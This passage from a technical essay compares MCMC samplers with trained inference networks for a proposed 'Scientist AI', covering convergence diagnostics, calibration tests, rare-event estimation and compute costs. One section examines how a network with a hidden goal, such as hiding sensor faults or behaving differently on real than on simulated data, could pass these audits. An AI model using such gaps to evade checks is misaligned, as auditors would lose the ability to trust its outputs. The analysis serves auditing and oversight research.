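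*OneFlowSBI* (2026) tested a newer network on 1,000 new simulated cases per task, after training on 30,000 simulations. Its posteriors were close to calibrated on most tasks, slightly overconfident on one, and clearly overconfident on a version of SLCP with 92 irrelevant measurements added. This network learns to generate the data as well as the unknowns so, unlike a network trained only to infer the unknowns, it also has to model the irrelevant measurements.

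Another approach is to correct the ranges after training. *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration* (2026) combines a trained network with conformal risk control, which uses separate calibration cases to limit how often the predicted ranges miss. On a synthetic test and on data from a 2010 measles outbreak in Malawi, coverage was close to the intended level, while the ranges from a standard method using MCMC were too wide. The extra width may come from the standard method's statistical model, so the result doesn't show that MCMC computed its posterior badly.

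### Estimating a small chance of harm

Good calibration on ordinary intervals is weak evidence of accuracy on rare events. Suppose a quantity has a Gaussian posterior, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit above which harm occurs. If a network gets the centre right but makes the standard deviation 10% too small, its 90% intervals will still contain the true value 86% of the time, but its estimate of the chance of harm will be about 1 in 56,000.

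Samplers have trouble with small probabilities for a different reason, which is that the event rarely occurs among the draws. For an event with probability p, the typical error after n independent draws is √(p(1 − p)/n). Estimating a probability near 0.3 with an error of 0.05 takes 0.3 × 0.7/0.05² = 84 draws. For rare events, the error relative to p matters more, and it is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of times the event occurs. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 occurrences, or about a million draws if p is 1 in 10,000.

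A system that only has to decide whether to block an action may need far fewer draws. If the chance of harm were 1 in 100, 300 independent draws would all be harmless only about 5% of the time. So 300 harmless draws are fairly strong evidence that the chance is below 1 in 100. Equally strong evidence that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless draws.

When a precise estimate is needed, SMC can reach a rare event in stages, a method called splitting. Suppose frost damage occurs below 2°C and the program predicts tonight's lowest temperature in the greenhouse. The chance that it falls below 8°C is one in ten. If it does, the chance that it also falls below 6°C is one in ten, and the same holds for 4°C and then 2°C. The program keeps the particles below 8°C, copies them until it has the full number again, and moves the copies with MCMC steps that keep them below 8°C. It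 repeats this at 6°C and 4°C, then multiplies the four fractions to estimate the chance of frost damage.

With n particles per level, the relative variance of each estimated fraction is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1n) = 9/n. In an idealized run the four estimates are independent, so the relative variance of their product is about 36/n. An error of 10% requires a relative variance of 0.01, so n = 3,600. The four levels together then use 14,400 particles, about a seventieth of the million draws needed without splitting.

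The MCMC moves add to the compute that splitting needs. If each copied particle needs 10 moves, the last three levels take 108,000 target evaluations, and with 100 moves they take more than a million. But the direct method also needs several MCMC steps per independent draw. If splitting needs the same number per copied particle, it keeps its 70-fold advantage.

Splitting works well when mild cases lead gradually to severe ones. Suppose instead that the harm comes entirely from one theory with a posterior probability of 0.001, and that the harm has a one in ten chance under that theory. On average, only 3.6 of the first 3,600 particles will come from that theory, and about 3% of runs will have none. Unless later moves can switch between theories, those runs will estimate the chance of harm as zero.

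The program needs fewer draws if it can compute each theory's chance of harm without simulating outcomes. For an error of 10%, it then needs about 100 draws of the dangerous theory, which means about 100,000 draws in total. If all the theories gave the same chance of harm, a single draw would be enough.

A network can output a probability such as 1 in 10,000 in one pass, but that pass doesn't show how large the error is. The difficulty of estimating such a small probability shifts to training, where a million simulated cases would contain only about 100 harms across all the situations the network has to learn. Errors in small probabilities also add little to the usual training penalty. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 and the network outputs 1 in 100,000, the average penalty rises by only 0.00014. The network's small errors on the three greenhouse explanations raise it by 0.0034, about 24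 times as much.

An objective that compares logarithms, like the GFlowNet rule, adds (ln 10)², or about 5.3, to the penalty when the model gives an explanation a tenth of its correct probability, however rare the explanation is. But the penalty applies only when training evaluates that explanation, which may happen rarely.

### Does more compute always improve the network?

Bengio and colleagues argue that developers can keep spending more on training the Scientist AI's networks, making them as large as they can afford, and "always get improvements in performance". The training objective reaches zero only when the network gives exactly the right conditional probabilities, and the training cases don't run out because they are synthetic.

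The claim about the optimum is correct except, as they discuss, when a query assumes something with probability zero. The conditional probability is then 0/0, so any answer satisfies the objective. Queries that assume something very unlikely do have a correct answer, but few training cases will resemble them unless developers deliberately generate such cases.

The word "always" is harder to justify. A perfect network would have zero loss, but optimization error may remain however long training runs. The loss may also be low only on explanations encountered during training, as with the missing faulty sensor.

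The experiments better support a weaker claim, that extra compute usually helps. Cremer and colleagues' larger encoders had smaller gaps, and the energy-based networks improved steadily with more samples. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder with too much capacity can overfit its training set and generalize worse. Unlimited simulated data should mostly prevent this overfitting, so the objection seems less serious for the Scientist AI.

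Bengio and his co-authors also accept that a finite network cannot give the most accurate answer to every query. They call the remaining doubt "computational uncertainty", because more computation could reduce it without more real data. They suggest a stricter threshold when the interval around an estimate is wide. For example, a guardrail with a 1% limit might block an action with an estimated risk of 0.8% if the interval extends to 2%.

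A fixed number of layers also limits how many sequential steps a network can perform, and making the layers wider adds arithmetic but no more steps. Suppose a theory uses a complicated rule to predict the greenhouse's state each hour from its state the hour before, and the query is about the state after 1,000 hours. A network with 100 layers that applies the rule once per layer reaches only hour 100.

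To finish in time, each layer would have to jump ahead ten hours at once. If the rule has a formula for this, the network may learn it. Otherwise, it could store the result for every possible state. With 30 yes-or-no variables, this table has a billion entries and takes up about 4 gigabytes, which is feasible. With 60 variables, it has 10^18 entries. Computer scientists expect that some problems require either the long sequence or the enormous table, although nobody has proved it.

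Bengio and his co-authors can add layers, or let the system generate intermediate explanations before it answers. Both changes add sequential steps, which can improve accuracy where width alone cannot. They also make each query slower and increase the compute it uses. If a trained network carries out those steps, they also give it more opportunity to learn the kind of search that worries Hubinger and colleagues.

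## What can be checked about a sampler's answer that cannot be checked about a network's?

Anyone with the code can run an explicit sampler again from a different starting point, and if the two runs disagree, at least one is wrong. Repeating a network's forward pass reveals nothing, because it returns the same numbers. A sampler's answer is therefore easier to check, although agreement between runs does not prove that they are right. A network's answer to a single query can also be tested if a program can compute the network's probability of generating each sample.

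### Comparing chains from different starting points

The standard comparison uses a number called R̂ (pronounced "R-hat"). The program runs several chains from scattered starting points and discards the early steps, known as the warm-up. It then computes W, the average variance within a chain, and B, the variance of the chains' averages. Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Nested R̂*, define

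R̂ = √(1 + B/W).

If every chain has reached the target, the averages nearly coincide and R̂ is close to 1. Take the two equal Gaussians at −6 and +6 again, with four chains of 1,000 nearly independent draws each:

| Where the chains are | Chain averages | B | W | R̂ | Estimated mean | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at each peak | −6, −6, 6, 6 | 48 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All four at +6 | 6.03, 5.98, 6.01, 5.98 | 0.0006 | 1 | 1.0003 | 6 | 0 |

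When the chains split between the peaks, R̂ is far too high, which correctly shows that they have not mixed. The estimated mean is right only because the starting points happened to divide evenly between the peaks. When all four chains are stuck at +6, R̂ is close to 1, as it would be if they had mixed, but the estimated mean is off by 6.

If each starting point is equally likely to lead to either peak, all four chains end up at the same one in an eighth of runs. If a peak attracts only 5% of starting points, four chains all miss it 81% of the time, even if it holds half the posterior probability.

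Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend at least four chains, an R̂ below 1.01 and a total ESS above 400. The original R̂ threshold was 1.1, but they found that R̂ can fall below 1.1 long before the chains converge. Their ESS estimate combines correlation within each chain with disagreement between chains. When the four chains above split between the peaks, their 4,000 draws therefore have an ESS of only about two, the number of peaks found.

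A newer version of R̂ detects more kinds of disagreement between chains. The older version already split each chain in half and treated the halves as separate chains, so that a slow drift would register as disagreement. The newer one also replaces the draws with their ranks, which keeps a few extreme values from hiding a difference. It then repeats the calculation on each draw's distance from the median, to catch chains with the same centre but different spreads. In one simulated test, one of four chains had a third of the variance of the others. The older R̂ stayed well below 1.1, while the newer one revealed the problem.

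R̂ applies to one quantity at a time. With two chains at each peak, R̂ for x is 7, but R̂ for x² is about 1, because x² has the same distribution at both peaks. Someone who only needs the average of x² has the right answer. For a posterior over theories, an auditor could compute R̂ for the chance of harm that each sampled theory implies. But chains can match in the middle of a distribution and differ in its tails, so Vehtari and colleagues also recommend a separate ESS for the 5% and 95% quantiles. Even from those, an auditor would learn little about an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

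Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, compute R̂ separately at each quantile, which catches some failures that other versions of R̂ miss. They still call diagnosing convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".

### Thousands of short chains

A graphics processor can sometimes run thousands of chains almost as quickly as one. On a two-dimensional test problem, Margossian and colleagues found that four chains needed 200 to 400 steps after warm-up to reach their target precision, while 512 chains needed only one. Ordinary R̂ is a poor test for such short chains. Even after a perfect warm-up, it can't fall below about √(1 + 1/n), where n is the effective sample size of a single chain. Each of the 512 chains would need about 50 effective draws to bring R̂ below 1.01, although together they reach the target precision after one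 step.

Nested R̂ compares groups of chains instead. All the chains in a group start from the same point but use different random numbers. Once they have forgotten their starting point, the group averages differ only by random noise, which shrinks as the groups grow. If they have not forgotten it, the groups keep disagreeing however large they are. With one draw per chain and M chains per group, the threshold is

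√(1 + 1/M + τ),

where τ is the tolerated influence of the starting points. With M = 128 and τ = 0.0001, this is about 1.004.

Margossian and colleagues tested nested R̂ on six targets, using 16 groups of 128 chains. When nested R̂ was near the threshold, the errors were close to those expected from converged chains. On a 100-dimensional target with two well-separated peaks, nested R̂ stayed large after 1,000 warm-up steps, correctly showing that the chains had not mixed.

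But 2,048 chains split into 16 groups have only 16 starting points. If 5% of starting points lead to a particular peak, all 16 groups miss it 44% of the time. With 256 groups of eight chains, the chance that every group misses it is about two in a million. Both arrangements fall within the range that Margossian and colleagues recommend for 2,048 chains, so an auditor worried about missing a theory should prefer more groups.

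The starting points must also be spread widely enough. If every chain starts at nearly the same wrong place, the chains agree from the beginning, and R̂ is close to 1 even though they have not converged. For a Gaussian target, Margossian and colleagues prove that the test is reliable only if the spread of the starting points is large enough relative to their average distance from the target's centre.

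### What the record of a run adds

A saved run lists every state, proposal, target value and random number. In the greenhouse example, an auditor could confirm that the move from the vent to the sensor had a ratio of 0.12/0.06 and that the program rejected the heater because 0.41 exceeds one sixth. In a long run, an auditor can find frequent errors by rechecking a random selection of steps. If 1% of the steps were wrong, a random selection of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one error.

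The record can also show why a run failed. An acceptance rate near zero means the proposed moves are too large, and a plot of the states over time (a trace) may show that the chain is drifting or stuck. With parallel tempering, the auditor can count round trips between the lowest and highest temperatures. With sequential Monte Carlo, the auditor can check the effective sample size at every stage. But a chain that never leaves one of the posterior's two peaks can still have an ideal acceptance rate and a trace that looks normal.

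An auditor who suspects that the run missed a particular theory can compute that theory's unnormalized target value in one evaluation and compare it with the values in the record, without knowing the normalizing constant. If the theory scores as high as the theories the chain visited most, the run is probably incomplete. The auditor can also start a new chain from that theory. Both tests require the auditor to think of the theory first.

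### Why no test can certify convergence in general

In *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) asked whether a better diagnostic could determine if a chain has converged. In their version of the problem, the diagnostic receives the chain's code and a proposed running time t. It only has to distinguish a chain that is close to its target by time t from one that is still far from its target at some later time.

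| What the diagnostic has to decide | Computational difficulty |
|---|---|
| Whether the chain has converged from a given starting point | SZK-hard |
| Whether it converges from every starting point | coNP-hard |
| The same, without any limit on the chain's mixing time | PSPACE-complete |

In the two easier versions, the diagnostic is given a correct upper limit on the mixing time. SZK (statistical zero knowledge) includes the problem of deciding whether two programs that output random samples have nearly the same distribution or very different ones. A standard coNP-hard problem is to show that no assignment of yes-or-no values to a formula's variables makes the formula true. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The results apply to every possible diagnostic. Most computer scientists believe that none of these hard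 problems has an efficient general solution.

Certifying that a chain mixes fast from every starting point can require a diagnostic to establish that no theory satisfies a certain formula. Suppose that at each step a chain jumps to a random one of a billion theories, except that any theory satisfying the formula holds the chain for about 1,000 steps. If no theory satisfies the formula, the chain mixes in one step from every starting point. If a single theory does, a chain that starts there takes over 1,000 steps to mix, but chains that start elsewhere would almost certainly never reveal this.

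These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out proofs for particular chains. For log-concave targets, the running-time bounds guarantee convergence without any diagnostic. For an arbitrary posterior, R̂ and the other tests can show that a run has not converged but cannot prove that it has. The same difficulty applies to networks, because checking a network's samples against a posterior also means comparing two distributions.

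### Checking a network on simulated data

The most common test for networks is simulation-based calibration, or SBC, which *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) set out as a general procedure. The test draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, and takes, say, nine posterior draws from the network. It then counts how many of the nine fall below the true value. If the network's posteriors are correct, the true value and the nine draws come from the same distribution, so each count from 0 to 9 occurs 10% of the time. If the posteriors are Gaussian with half the correct standard deviation, 0 and 9 each occur nearly a quarter of the time.

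A network can pass this test while ignoring the data. If it always returns the prior, the true value and the nine draws all come from the prior, so every count is equally likely. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) fix this in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* by ranking a quantity that also depends on the data, such as the likelihood. The true cause usually fits its own log better than causes drawn from the prior, so a network that ignores the log now fails. Their version breaks ties at random, so it also works for discrete theories.

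*Simulation-Based Inference*, a practical guide from 2025, gives 1,000 to 10,000 simulations as the usual requirement for this test. A trained network can process these quickly, so the test is routine. MCMC needs a new run for every simulated data set, which can make the test impractical.

SBC tests average calibration over simulated data sets, and the data set being analyzed may not be typical of them. If a network fails badly on one data set in 1,000, a test with 500 simulations has a 61% chance of including no such case. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the average. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Posterior SBC*, using MCMC on a model of 50 groups of observations. They wrote the model in two mathematically equivalent ways, and 500 rounds of SBC revealed no problem with either. Yet each version gave biased answers on one of two data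 sets. The sampler's diagnostics, including R̂, did give warnings in these cases.

To test the current query, Säilynoja and colleagues treat its posterior as a new prior. The program draws a value from this posterior, simulates additional data from it, computes a second posterior from the original and additional data together, and ranks the drawn value within the second posterior. If both posteriors are correct, the ranks are again uniform. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) points out that the network must then handle inputs twice the original size.

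Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a wrong method would stay consistent as data are added. A completely omitted theory is an exception. Suppose a network divides the probability correctly between the vent and the sensor but never returns the failing heater. The program then never simulates a log from a failing heater, and the second posterior omits it as well. The ranks are uniform because the network is doing exact inference under a prior without the heater. Ordinary SBC would do better here, since one simulated log in ten comes from a failing heater, but it would probably miss a theory with a prior probability of one in a million.

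*L-C2ST* (Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues, 2023) instead trains a classifier to distinguish true causes from the network's draws across many simulated data sets, then applies it to the current query. An output of 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish them. For the greenhouse log, the network gave the sensor a probability of 0.64 instead of 0.60, so an ideal classifier would output 0.60/(0.60 + 0.64), or about 0.48, for the sensor. A real classifier has to be accurate enough to detect such small differences, and Li and colleagues warn that the results can depend heavily on its design and training.

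### Weighting a network's own draws

There is a more direct test if a program can compute both the unnormalized target and the network's probability for each draw. Dividing the target value by the network's probability should always give the same number, the normalizing constant. For the greenhouse network:

| Explanation | Target value | Network's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open vent | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.222 |
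| Faulty sensor | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.188 |
| Failing heater | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.222 |

If the network were perfect, all three ratios would be 0.20. The differences show the network's error for this particular log, and using the ratios as importance weights corrects that error.

On larger problems, a few draws may have enormous weights, and the largest may not have been drawn yet. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) fit the generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest weights (the top 300 of 10,000 draws, for example). The estimated shape of the curve, k̂ ("k-hat"), describes how quickly the probability of very large weights falls off. The weights have a finite variance if k̂ is below 0.5, and they have no finite average if it is 1 or more. In their tests, estimates were usable up to a k̂ of about 0.7 and unreliable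 above it.

For smaller samples the threshold is stricter. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives the current rule for S draws as

k̂ < min(1 − 1/log₁₀ S, 0.7),

which is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for more than about 2,200.

For example, suppose the posterior is a one-dimensional Gaussian and the network returns a Gaussian whose standard deviation is s times the correct one. If s is below 1, the true value of k is 1 − s². A Gaussian that is 10% too narrow has k = 0.19, so weighting can correct it reliably. One with half the correct width has k = 0.75, which is over the limit. If the Gaussian is too wide, the weights have an upper bound and cause much less trouble.

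The k̂ diagnostic can test a network's draws for each query, which weakens the case for explicit samplers on grounds of checkability. Li and colleagues use k̂ to decide which answers to accept, although Säilynoja and colleagues say that amortized inference has no diagnostics similar to those for MCMC. Part of a sampler's advantage therefore comes from having an explicit density to compare against, which a network can have too. The sampler's outer loop also makes it possible to restart the search from other points.

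The weighting test works for normalizing flows and networks that generate an answer piece by piece, because they can give the probability of each draw. It doesn't work for a network that returns only an overall chance of harm, because there are no draws to weight. The same is true of the Scientist AI's Predictor when it answers directly instead of averaging over proposed statements.

The test can also miss an entire peak. If the network reproduces the Gaussian at +6 perfectly but never generates a draw near −6, all its weights are equal and k̂ does not detect the missing peak. Each weight is half the true normalizing constant, but that constant is unknown, so the size of the weights does not reveal the error.

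### Bounding the error from both sides

Bidirectional Monte Carlo relies on the fact that the value used to generate a simulated dataset is an exact sample from the posterior given that dataset. Averaging the log weights over the sampler's own draws gives a lower bound on the log normalizing constant, and averaging them over exact posterior samples gives an upper bound. In the greenhouse example, the bounds are −1.6128 and −1.6060, and the true value is ln 0.20 = −1.6094.

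The gap of 0.0068 is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions between the network's distribution and the posterior. Modrák and colleagues credit Grosse and colleagues (2016) and Domke (2021) with proposing to estimate this sum from simulated data sets.

This method can detect a missing peak. Suppose the peak at −6 holds half the probability, but the network samples from it only once in a million draws. The lower bound, computed from the network's own draws, is then 0.69 below the true value. The upper bound is about 6.2 above the true value, because half of the exact samples come from the missed peak, where the weights are huge. Ten simulated cases would almost certainly include at least one from that peak.

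For samplers whose output density is unknown, the program uses a series of intermediate distributions like those in SMC. It runs forward from a draw from the prior to get the lower bound, and backward from the known true value to get the upper bound. The average gap is at least the sum of the two divergences, so a small gap means the sampler's output is close to the posterior on average. This check relies on exact samples, which are not available to the diagnostics in Bhatnagar and colleagues' problem.

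This guarantee covers only simulated cases, because real data do not come with an exact sample. It also depends on how often the simulations include the theories that matter, since a theory that appears in one simulation in a billion will not widen the measured gap.

### What checking costs

Each chain needs its own warm-up, so the extra compute needed to run four chains instead of one depends on the length of the warm-up. If a user wants a total of 4,000 steps after a warm-up of 1,000, one chain takes 5,000 steps and four take 8,000 in total, or 1.6 times as many. If the warm-up takes 10,000 steps and the user needs only 400 afterwards, four chains take almost four times as many steps as one. Four chains run in parallel finish no later than one would.

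The ESS threshold can add more computation. Estimating a probability near 0.3 with an error of 0.05 takes 84 effective draws, but Vehtari and colleagues' tests require 400, nearly five times as many. Running many very short chains reduces latency but requires much more arithmetic. In Margossian and colleagues' two-dimensional example, 512 chains with 200 warm-up steps and one further step each take about 103,000 steps, while four chains with 200 warm-up steps and 300 further steps each take 2,000.

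Checking a network's answer isn't free either. To use the 0.7 threshold for k̂, a program needs about 2,200 draws and as many target evaluations. Suppose a draw and a target evaluation each take two billion operations, and four chains pass their tests after 8,000 steps in total:

| Method | Operations per query |
|---|---|
| Network, one unchecked pass | 2 billion |
| Network, 2,200 weighted draws | 8.8 trillion |
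| Four MCMC chains, 8,000 steps | 16 trillion |

In this example, the sampler uses 8,000 times as much arithmetic as the unchecked network but less than twice as much as the checked one, so the network loses most of its advantage in arithmetic if every answer has to pass a test of this kind. The network still has much lower latency because the weighted draws can all run in parallel, and a developer could check only a fraction of the queries.

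Posterior SBC takes far longer with a sampler than with a trained network. When Säilynoja and colleagues analyzed historical counts of lynx and hare pelts, the initial MCMC run took 10 seconds, while 500 rounds of posterior SBC took 2.5 hours, 900 times as long. They report that SBC takes only a few seconds with a trained network.

### Could a hidden goal pass these tests?

R̂ compares chains with each other, and k̂ compares a network's draws with the target. If the target comes from a learned network, neither shows whether the target's values are right. The earlier greenhouse network gave the sensor a tenth of its correct likelihood. Four chains run on that target would converge to the same wrong posterior, with R̂ close to 1, whether the error was accidental or the network had learned to hide sensor faults.

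SBC can reveal such a distortion if the simulator is independent of the learned likelihood, because the test compares two implementations of the same model. If the learned network also generates the simulated logs, the two implementations will match and the test will pass. Modrák and colleagues also note that SBC cannot detect a difference between the model and the process that produces real data, so a network that behaved correctly on simulated logs and differently on real ones could pass every round.

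Säilynoja and colleagues cite a case in which numerical errors in an equation solver changed the target distribution. The usual diagnostics could not detect the change, but Säilynoja and colleagues expect posterior SBC to reveal it, because such errors are unlikely to stay consistent as data accumulate. But a systematic bias against one theory could stay consistent. If a learned density always gave that theory a tenth of its proper weight, the result would be exact inference under a different prior.

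The tests are more informative about learned proposals because the target provides an independent check on them. Suppose a network proposes the heater only once in 10,000 steps when the chain is at the vent or the sensor, but proposes those two equally often when the chain is at the heater. To correct for this, the acceptance rule must reject nearly every move away from the heater. A chain that starts there will stay for about 1,100 steps on average, while chains that start at the vent or the sensor will rarely visit it. R̂ will reveal the disagreement if the auditor starts at least one chain at the heater and the warm-up ends before that chain leaves.

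An auditor looking for a hidden goal in the density has to check the scores. The record of an explicit run helps because it lists each theory the program evaluated and its score. The auditor can have people or a separately trained network rescore some of those theories, then look for a pattern in the differences. A network that returns only a single probability leaves no such list, but one that outputs its candidate theories and their scores would allow the same check without an outer sampling loop.

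## How many queries does it take for training a network to pay off?

In published comparisons, training a network has saved compute overall after anywhere from one query to about 600, when all the queries use the same statistical model. A general question-answering system would probably need far more queries, because its network would be larger and its developers would have to retrain it whenever the statistical model changed. Using an explicit sampler only for queries where the network's answer is doubtful keeps much of the speed-up, but those few queries can use most of the compute.

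### The break-even point

Suppose training takes a time T, the sampler takes S per query and the trained network takes N. Each query that the network answers saves S − N, so training pays off after

K = T/(S − N)

queries. N is usually tiny, so K is roughly the number of sampler runs that would fit into the training time.

For a model of grouped data, *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026) reports about 12 hours of training. The network then takes 4 seconds per data set, compared with about 35 minutes for Stan, a widely used MCMC program. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) tests a simple model of graphs on which MCMC is already fast. Sartor and Mentasti (2026), in *Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries*, separate the overlapping gravitational-wave signals of up to 16 pairs of stars, with eight unknowns per pair. The break-even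 points below are arithmetic from the reported times:

| Problem | Training | Sampler, per query | Network, per query | Break-even (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped data | 12 hours | 35 minutes | 4 seconds | 21 |
| Graphs | 39 minutes | 4 seconds | 0.002 seconds | 590 |
| Pairs of stars | 64 hours | 4.3 to 9.5 hours | 0.25 seconds | 7 to 15 |

The slower the sampler, therefore, the fewer queries it takes for a network to save more compute than its training used. Sartor and Mentasti's plan divides the frequency band into about 2,500 windows, each a separate query, so using a network to analyze the whole band once would save many times the compute used to train it.

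Counting simulations instead of time can give an even lower figure. *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) trains on about 300,000 simulations of pairs of stars that pass in front of each other. An MCMC analysis of one pair needs a similar number, so by this count training pays off after about one pair. The count leaves out the computation needed to update the network's weights, which matters less when each simulation is slow.

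All these figures count only one successful training run. Li and colleagues warn that developing a network may take many rounds of training, and ten full runs would multiply each break-even point by ten. The comparisons also treat an hour of training and an hour of sampling as equivalent, even if they ran on different hardware.

A single analysis can involve hundreds of queries. Kucharský and Bürkner's examples of uses that require repeated fits include cross-validation, tests of different assumptions and simulation-based calibration. For one of their mixture models, Stan took about 3 seconds per data set, while the network took 12 seconds for 500 data sets. They say that 500 Stan runs would have taken about a day, but at 3 seconds each the runs would take 25 minutes. If training took less than 25 minutes, one calibration test with 500 simulated data sets would be enough to make up for the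 training time.

### Running the sampler only on doubtful cases

Li and colleagues tested a scheme that tries the network first and uses slower methods only if the network's answer looks doubtful. For each data set, the network generates 2,000 draws, and the program accepts them if the data resemble the training simulations. Otherwise, it applies importance weights and accepts the weighted draws if k̂ is at most 0.7. If k̂ is higher, it runs 2,048 short chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and accepts their draws if nested R̂ is below 1.01.

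They used four models:

- The first describes extreme values and has 3 unknowns. They simulated its 1,000 data sets from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training, to imitate unfamiliar data.
- The second predicts yes-or-no responses and has 10 unknowns. Its 10,000 data sets came from the same simulator as the training data.
- The third relates the strength of a stimulus to the chance of a correct response. It has 5 unknowns, and they applied it to 8,526 data sets from experiments on mice.
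- The fourth describes how people make quick choices between two options. It has 6 unknowns, and they applied it to 15,000 people who had taken an online psychological test.

They reported these results, with times in minutes:

| | Extreme values | Yes-or-no responses | Mouse responses | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 | 0.8 | 6 | 85 |
| Accepted straight from the network | 523 | 9,519 | 7,213 | 13,498 |
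| Time for this step | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Accepted after weighting | 357 | 425 | 1,215 | 827 |
| Time for this step | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4 | 47 |
| Sent to the sampler | 120 | 56 | 98 | 675 |
| Accepted from the sampler | 87 | 56 | 69 | 554 |
| Time for this step | 11 | 4 | 26 | 526 |
| Total time | 15 | 5 | 37 | 659 |
| Estimated time with the sampler alone | 85 | 688 | 2,217 | 11,594 |

For the decision model, the sampler alone would take 11,594 minutes for 15,000 people, or about 46 seconds each. Training took 85 minutes, or 5,100 seconds, and the network's own time per person is negligible, so training pays off after about 5,100/46, or 110 people. The same arithmetic for all four models gives:

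| | Extreme values | Yes-or-no responses | Mouse responses | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler alone, seconds per data set | 5 | 4 | 16 | 46 |
| Break-even, data sets | 35 | 12 | 23 | 110 |
| Share sent to the sampler | 12% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Speed-up of the mixed scheme, as reported | over 5 | 120 | 60 | 15 |

These break-even points are for a network that answers every query itself. All of them are far below the number of data sets in the study, and would still be far below it for all four models even with ten training runs per model.

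Across all four problems, the mixed scheme took about half a day on one GPU, compared with an estimated ten days for the sampler alone. The few data sets that reached the sampler accounted for roughly 70% to 80% of the running time in every problem, so further savings would have to come mainly from sending fewer data sets to the sampler or making it faster.

Li and colleagues estimated the time for the sampler alone rather than measuring it. Their estimates are within about 10% of the average time per escalated case multiplied by the number of data sets. If ordinary cases take less time than escalated ones, the estimates are too high and the true break-even points are later. The break-even points also depend on the choice of sampler, because a few longer chains might need far less arithmetic than 2,048 short ones.

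The totals also omit some work. The sampler failed its convergence test on 33 extreme-value data sets, 29 mouse data sets and 121 people in the decision study, and Li and colleagues note that such cases need longer runs. If each of the 121 reruns took ten times as long as an ordinary run, together they would add about 940 minutes to both totals, and the speed-up would fall from about 18 (11,594/659) to about 8.

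### Accuracy of the answers that skip the sampler

Draws accepted straight from the network were somewhat less accurate than weighted draws or those from the sampler, though still good on most data sets. The first check measures only how unusual the data are, but Li and colleagues found that the network sometimes gave poor answers on data that looked familiar. They varied the share of training-like data that the check would flag from 1% to 50%, and the typical quality of the accepted answers changed little.

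They therefore suggest weighting every answer when accuracy matters most. In the decision study, weighting took about 1.9 seconds per person, so weighting all 15,000 would take about 470 minutes instead of 47. If no additional cases went to the sampler, the total would rise from 659 to about 1,080 minutes and the speed-up would fall from about 18 to about 11. For the mouse data, the speed-up would fall from about 60 to about 38. A safety-motivated system that has enough compute for the mixed scheme probably has enough for this extra step, provided its network can compute the probability of each draw.

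The scheme also starts its chains from the network's draws. In two of the four problems, this shortened the warm-up even though the program had already rejected those draws as an answer. But these chains are likely to miss any peak that the network missed. Adding some starting points chosen without the network would be safer, but would lengthen the warm-up.

### Average cost and the escalated share

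Let Q be the number of queries between training runs and e the share that reaches the sampler. If N now includes the routine checks and weighting, the average cost per query is

T/Q + N + e·S.

For the decision study, the average time per query is about 2.6 seconds: 0.34 for training, 0.19 for the network and weighting, and 0.045 × 47 = 2.1 for the sampler. If half the queries reached the sampler, the average would be about 24 seconds. Even if training and the network took no time, the speed-up could not exceed 1/e, which is about 22 when e is 4.5% and 2 when e is 50%.

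The formula uses the sampler's time on escalated queries, which may be harder than average. Suppose a sampler takes 10 seconds on ordinary queries and 200 seconds on the 5% that escalate. Ignoring training and the network's own time, the mixed scheme averages 0.05 × 200 = 10 seconds per query. The sampler alone averages 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 19.5 seconds, so the mixed scheme is only about twice as fast. If the escalated queries also took 10 seconds, it would be 20 times as fast.

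Li and colleagues' results show little of this effect, perhaps because every sampler run had the same number of steps and the difficult cases failed the convergence test. A system that needed answers for those cases would have to run the sampler longer.

Queries that differ from the training data are escalated more often. When the test data came from the training simulator, the first check flagged 4.8% of data sets, close to the 5% false-alarm rate that Li and colleagues chose. For the extreme-value model, tested on data from a wider prior, it flagged 48%, and 12% of all data sets eventually reached the sampler. The two models differ in other ways, but the shift in the data probably explains much of the gap.

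Each group of these data sets used one model with a fixed set of unknowns, and general questions are likely to vary more. Li and colleagues caution that training can become harder with more than about ten unknowns, although Sartor and Mentasti's largest network handles 128. The networks for grouped data work for different numbers of groups, but usually only within the range used in training.

If every kind of question needed its own network, training one for a rare kind might never save compute overall. With a break-even point of 110 queries, a kind of question that comes up 20 times should go straight to the sampler. A single network for all kinds, as in the Scientist AI proposal, can spread its training compute over every query, but it has more to learn. We can't infer from the four small models in Li and colleagues' study how large the escalated share would be for such a network.

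### When the model changes

If the simulator used in training changes, developers may have to retrain the network and start counting queries toward break-even from zero again. *VROOM-SBI* (Pal and Jagannathan, 2026) describes this problem in radio astronomy. An earlier network worked only for a fixed set of frequencies and a fixed resolution. Astronomers often change these during an analysis, and each change required retraining. An explicit sampler needs no training and can use the new model immediately, but it has to rerun any old query whose answer is still needed.

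The Scientist AI would face the same problem. New evidence changes the posterior over the theories used to simulate its training cases, so its inference network gradually goes out of date.

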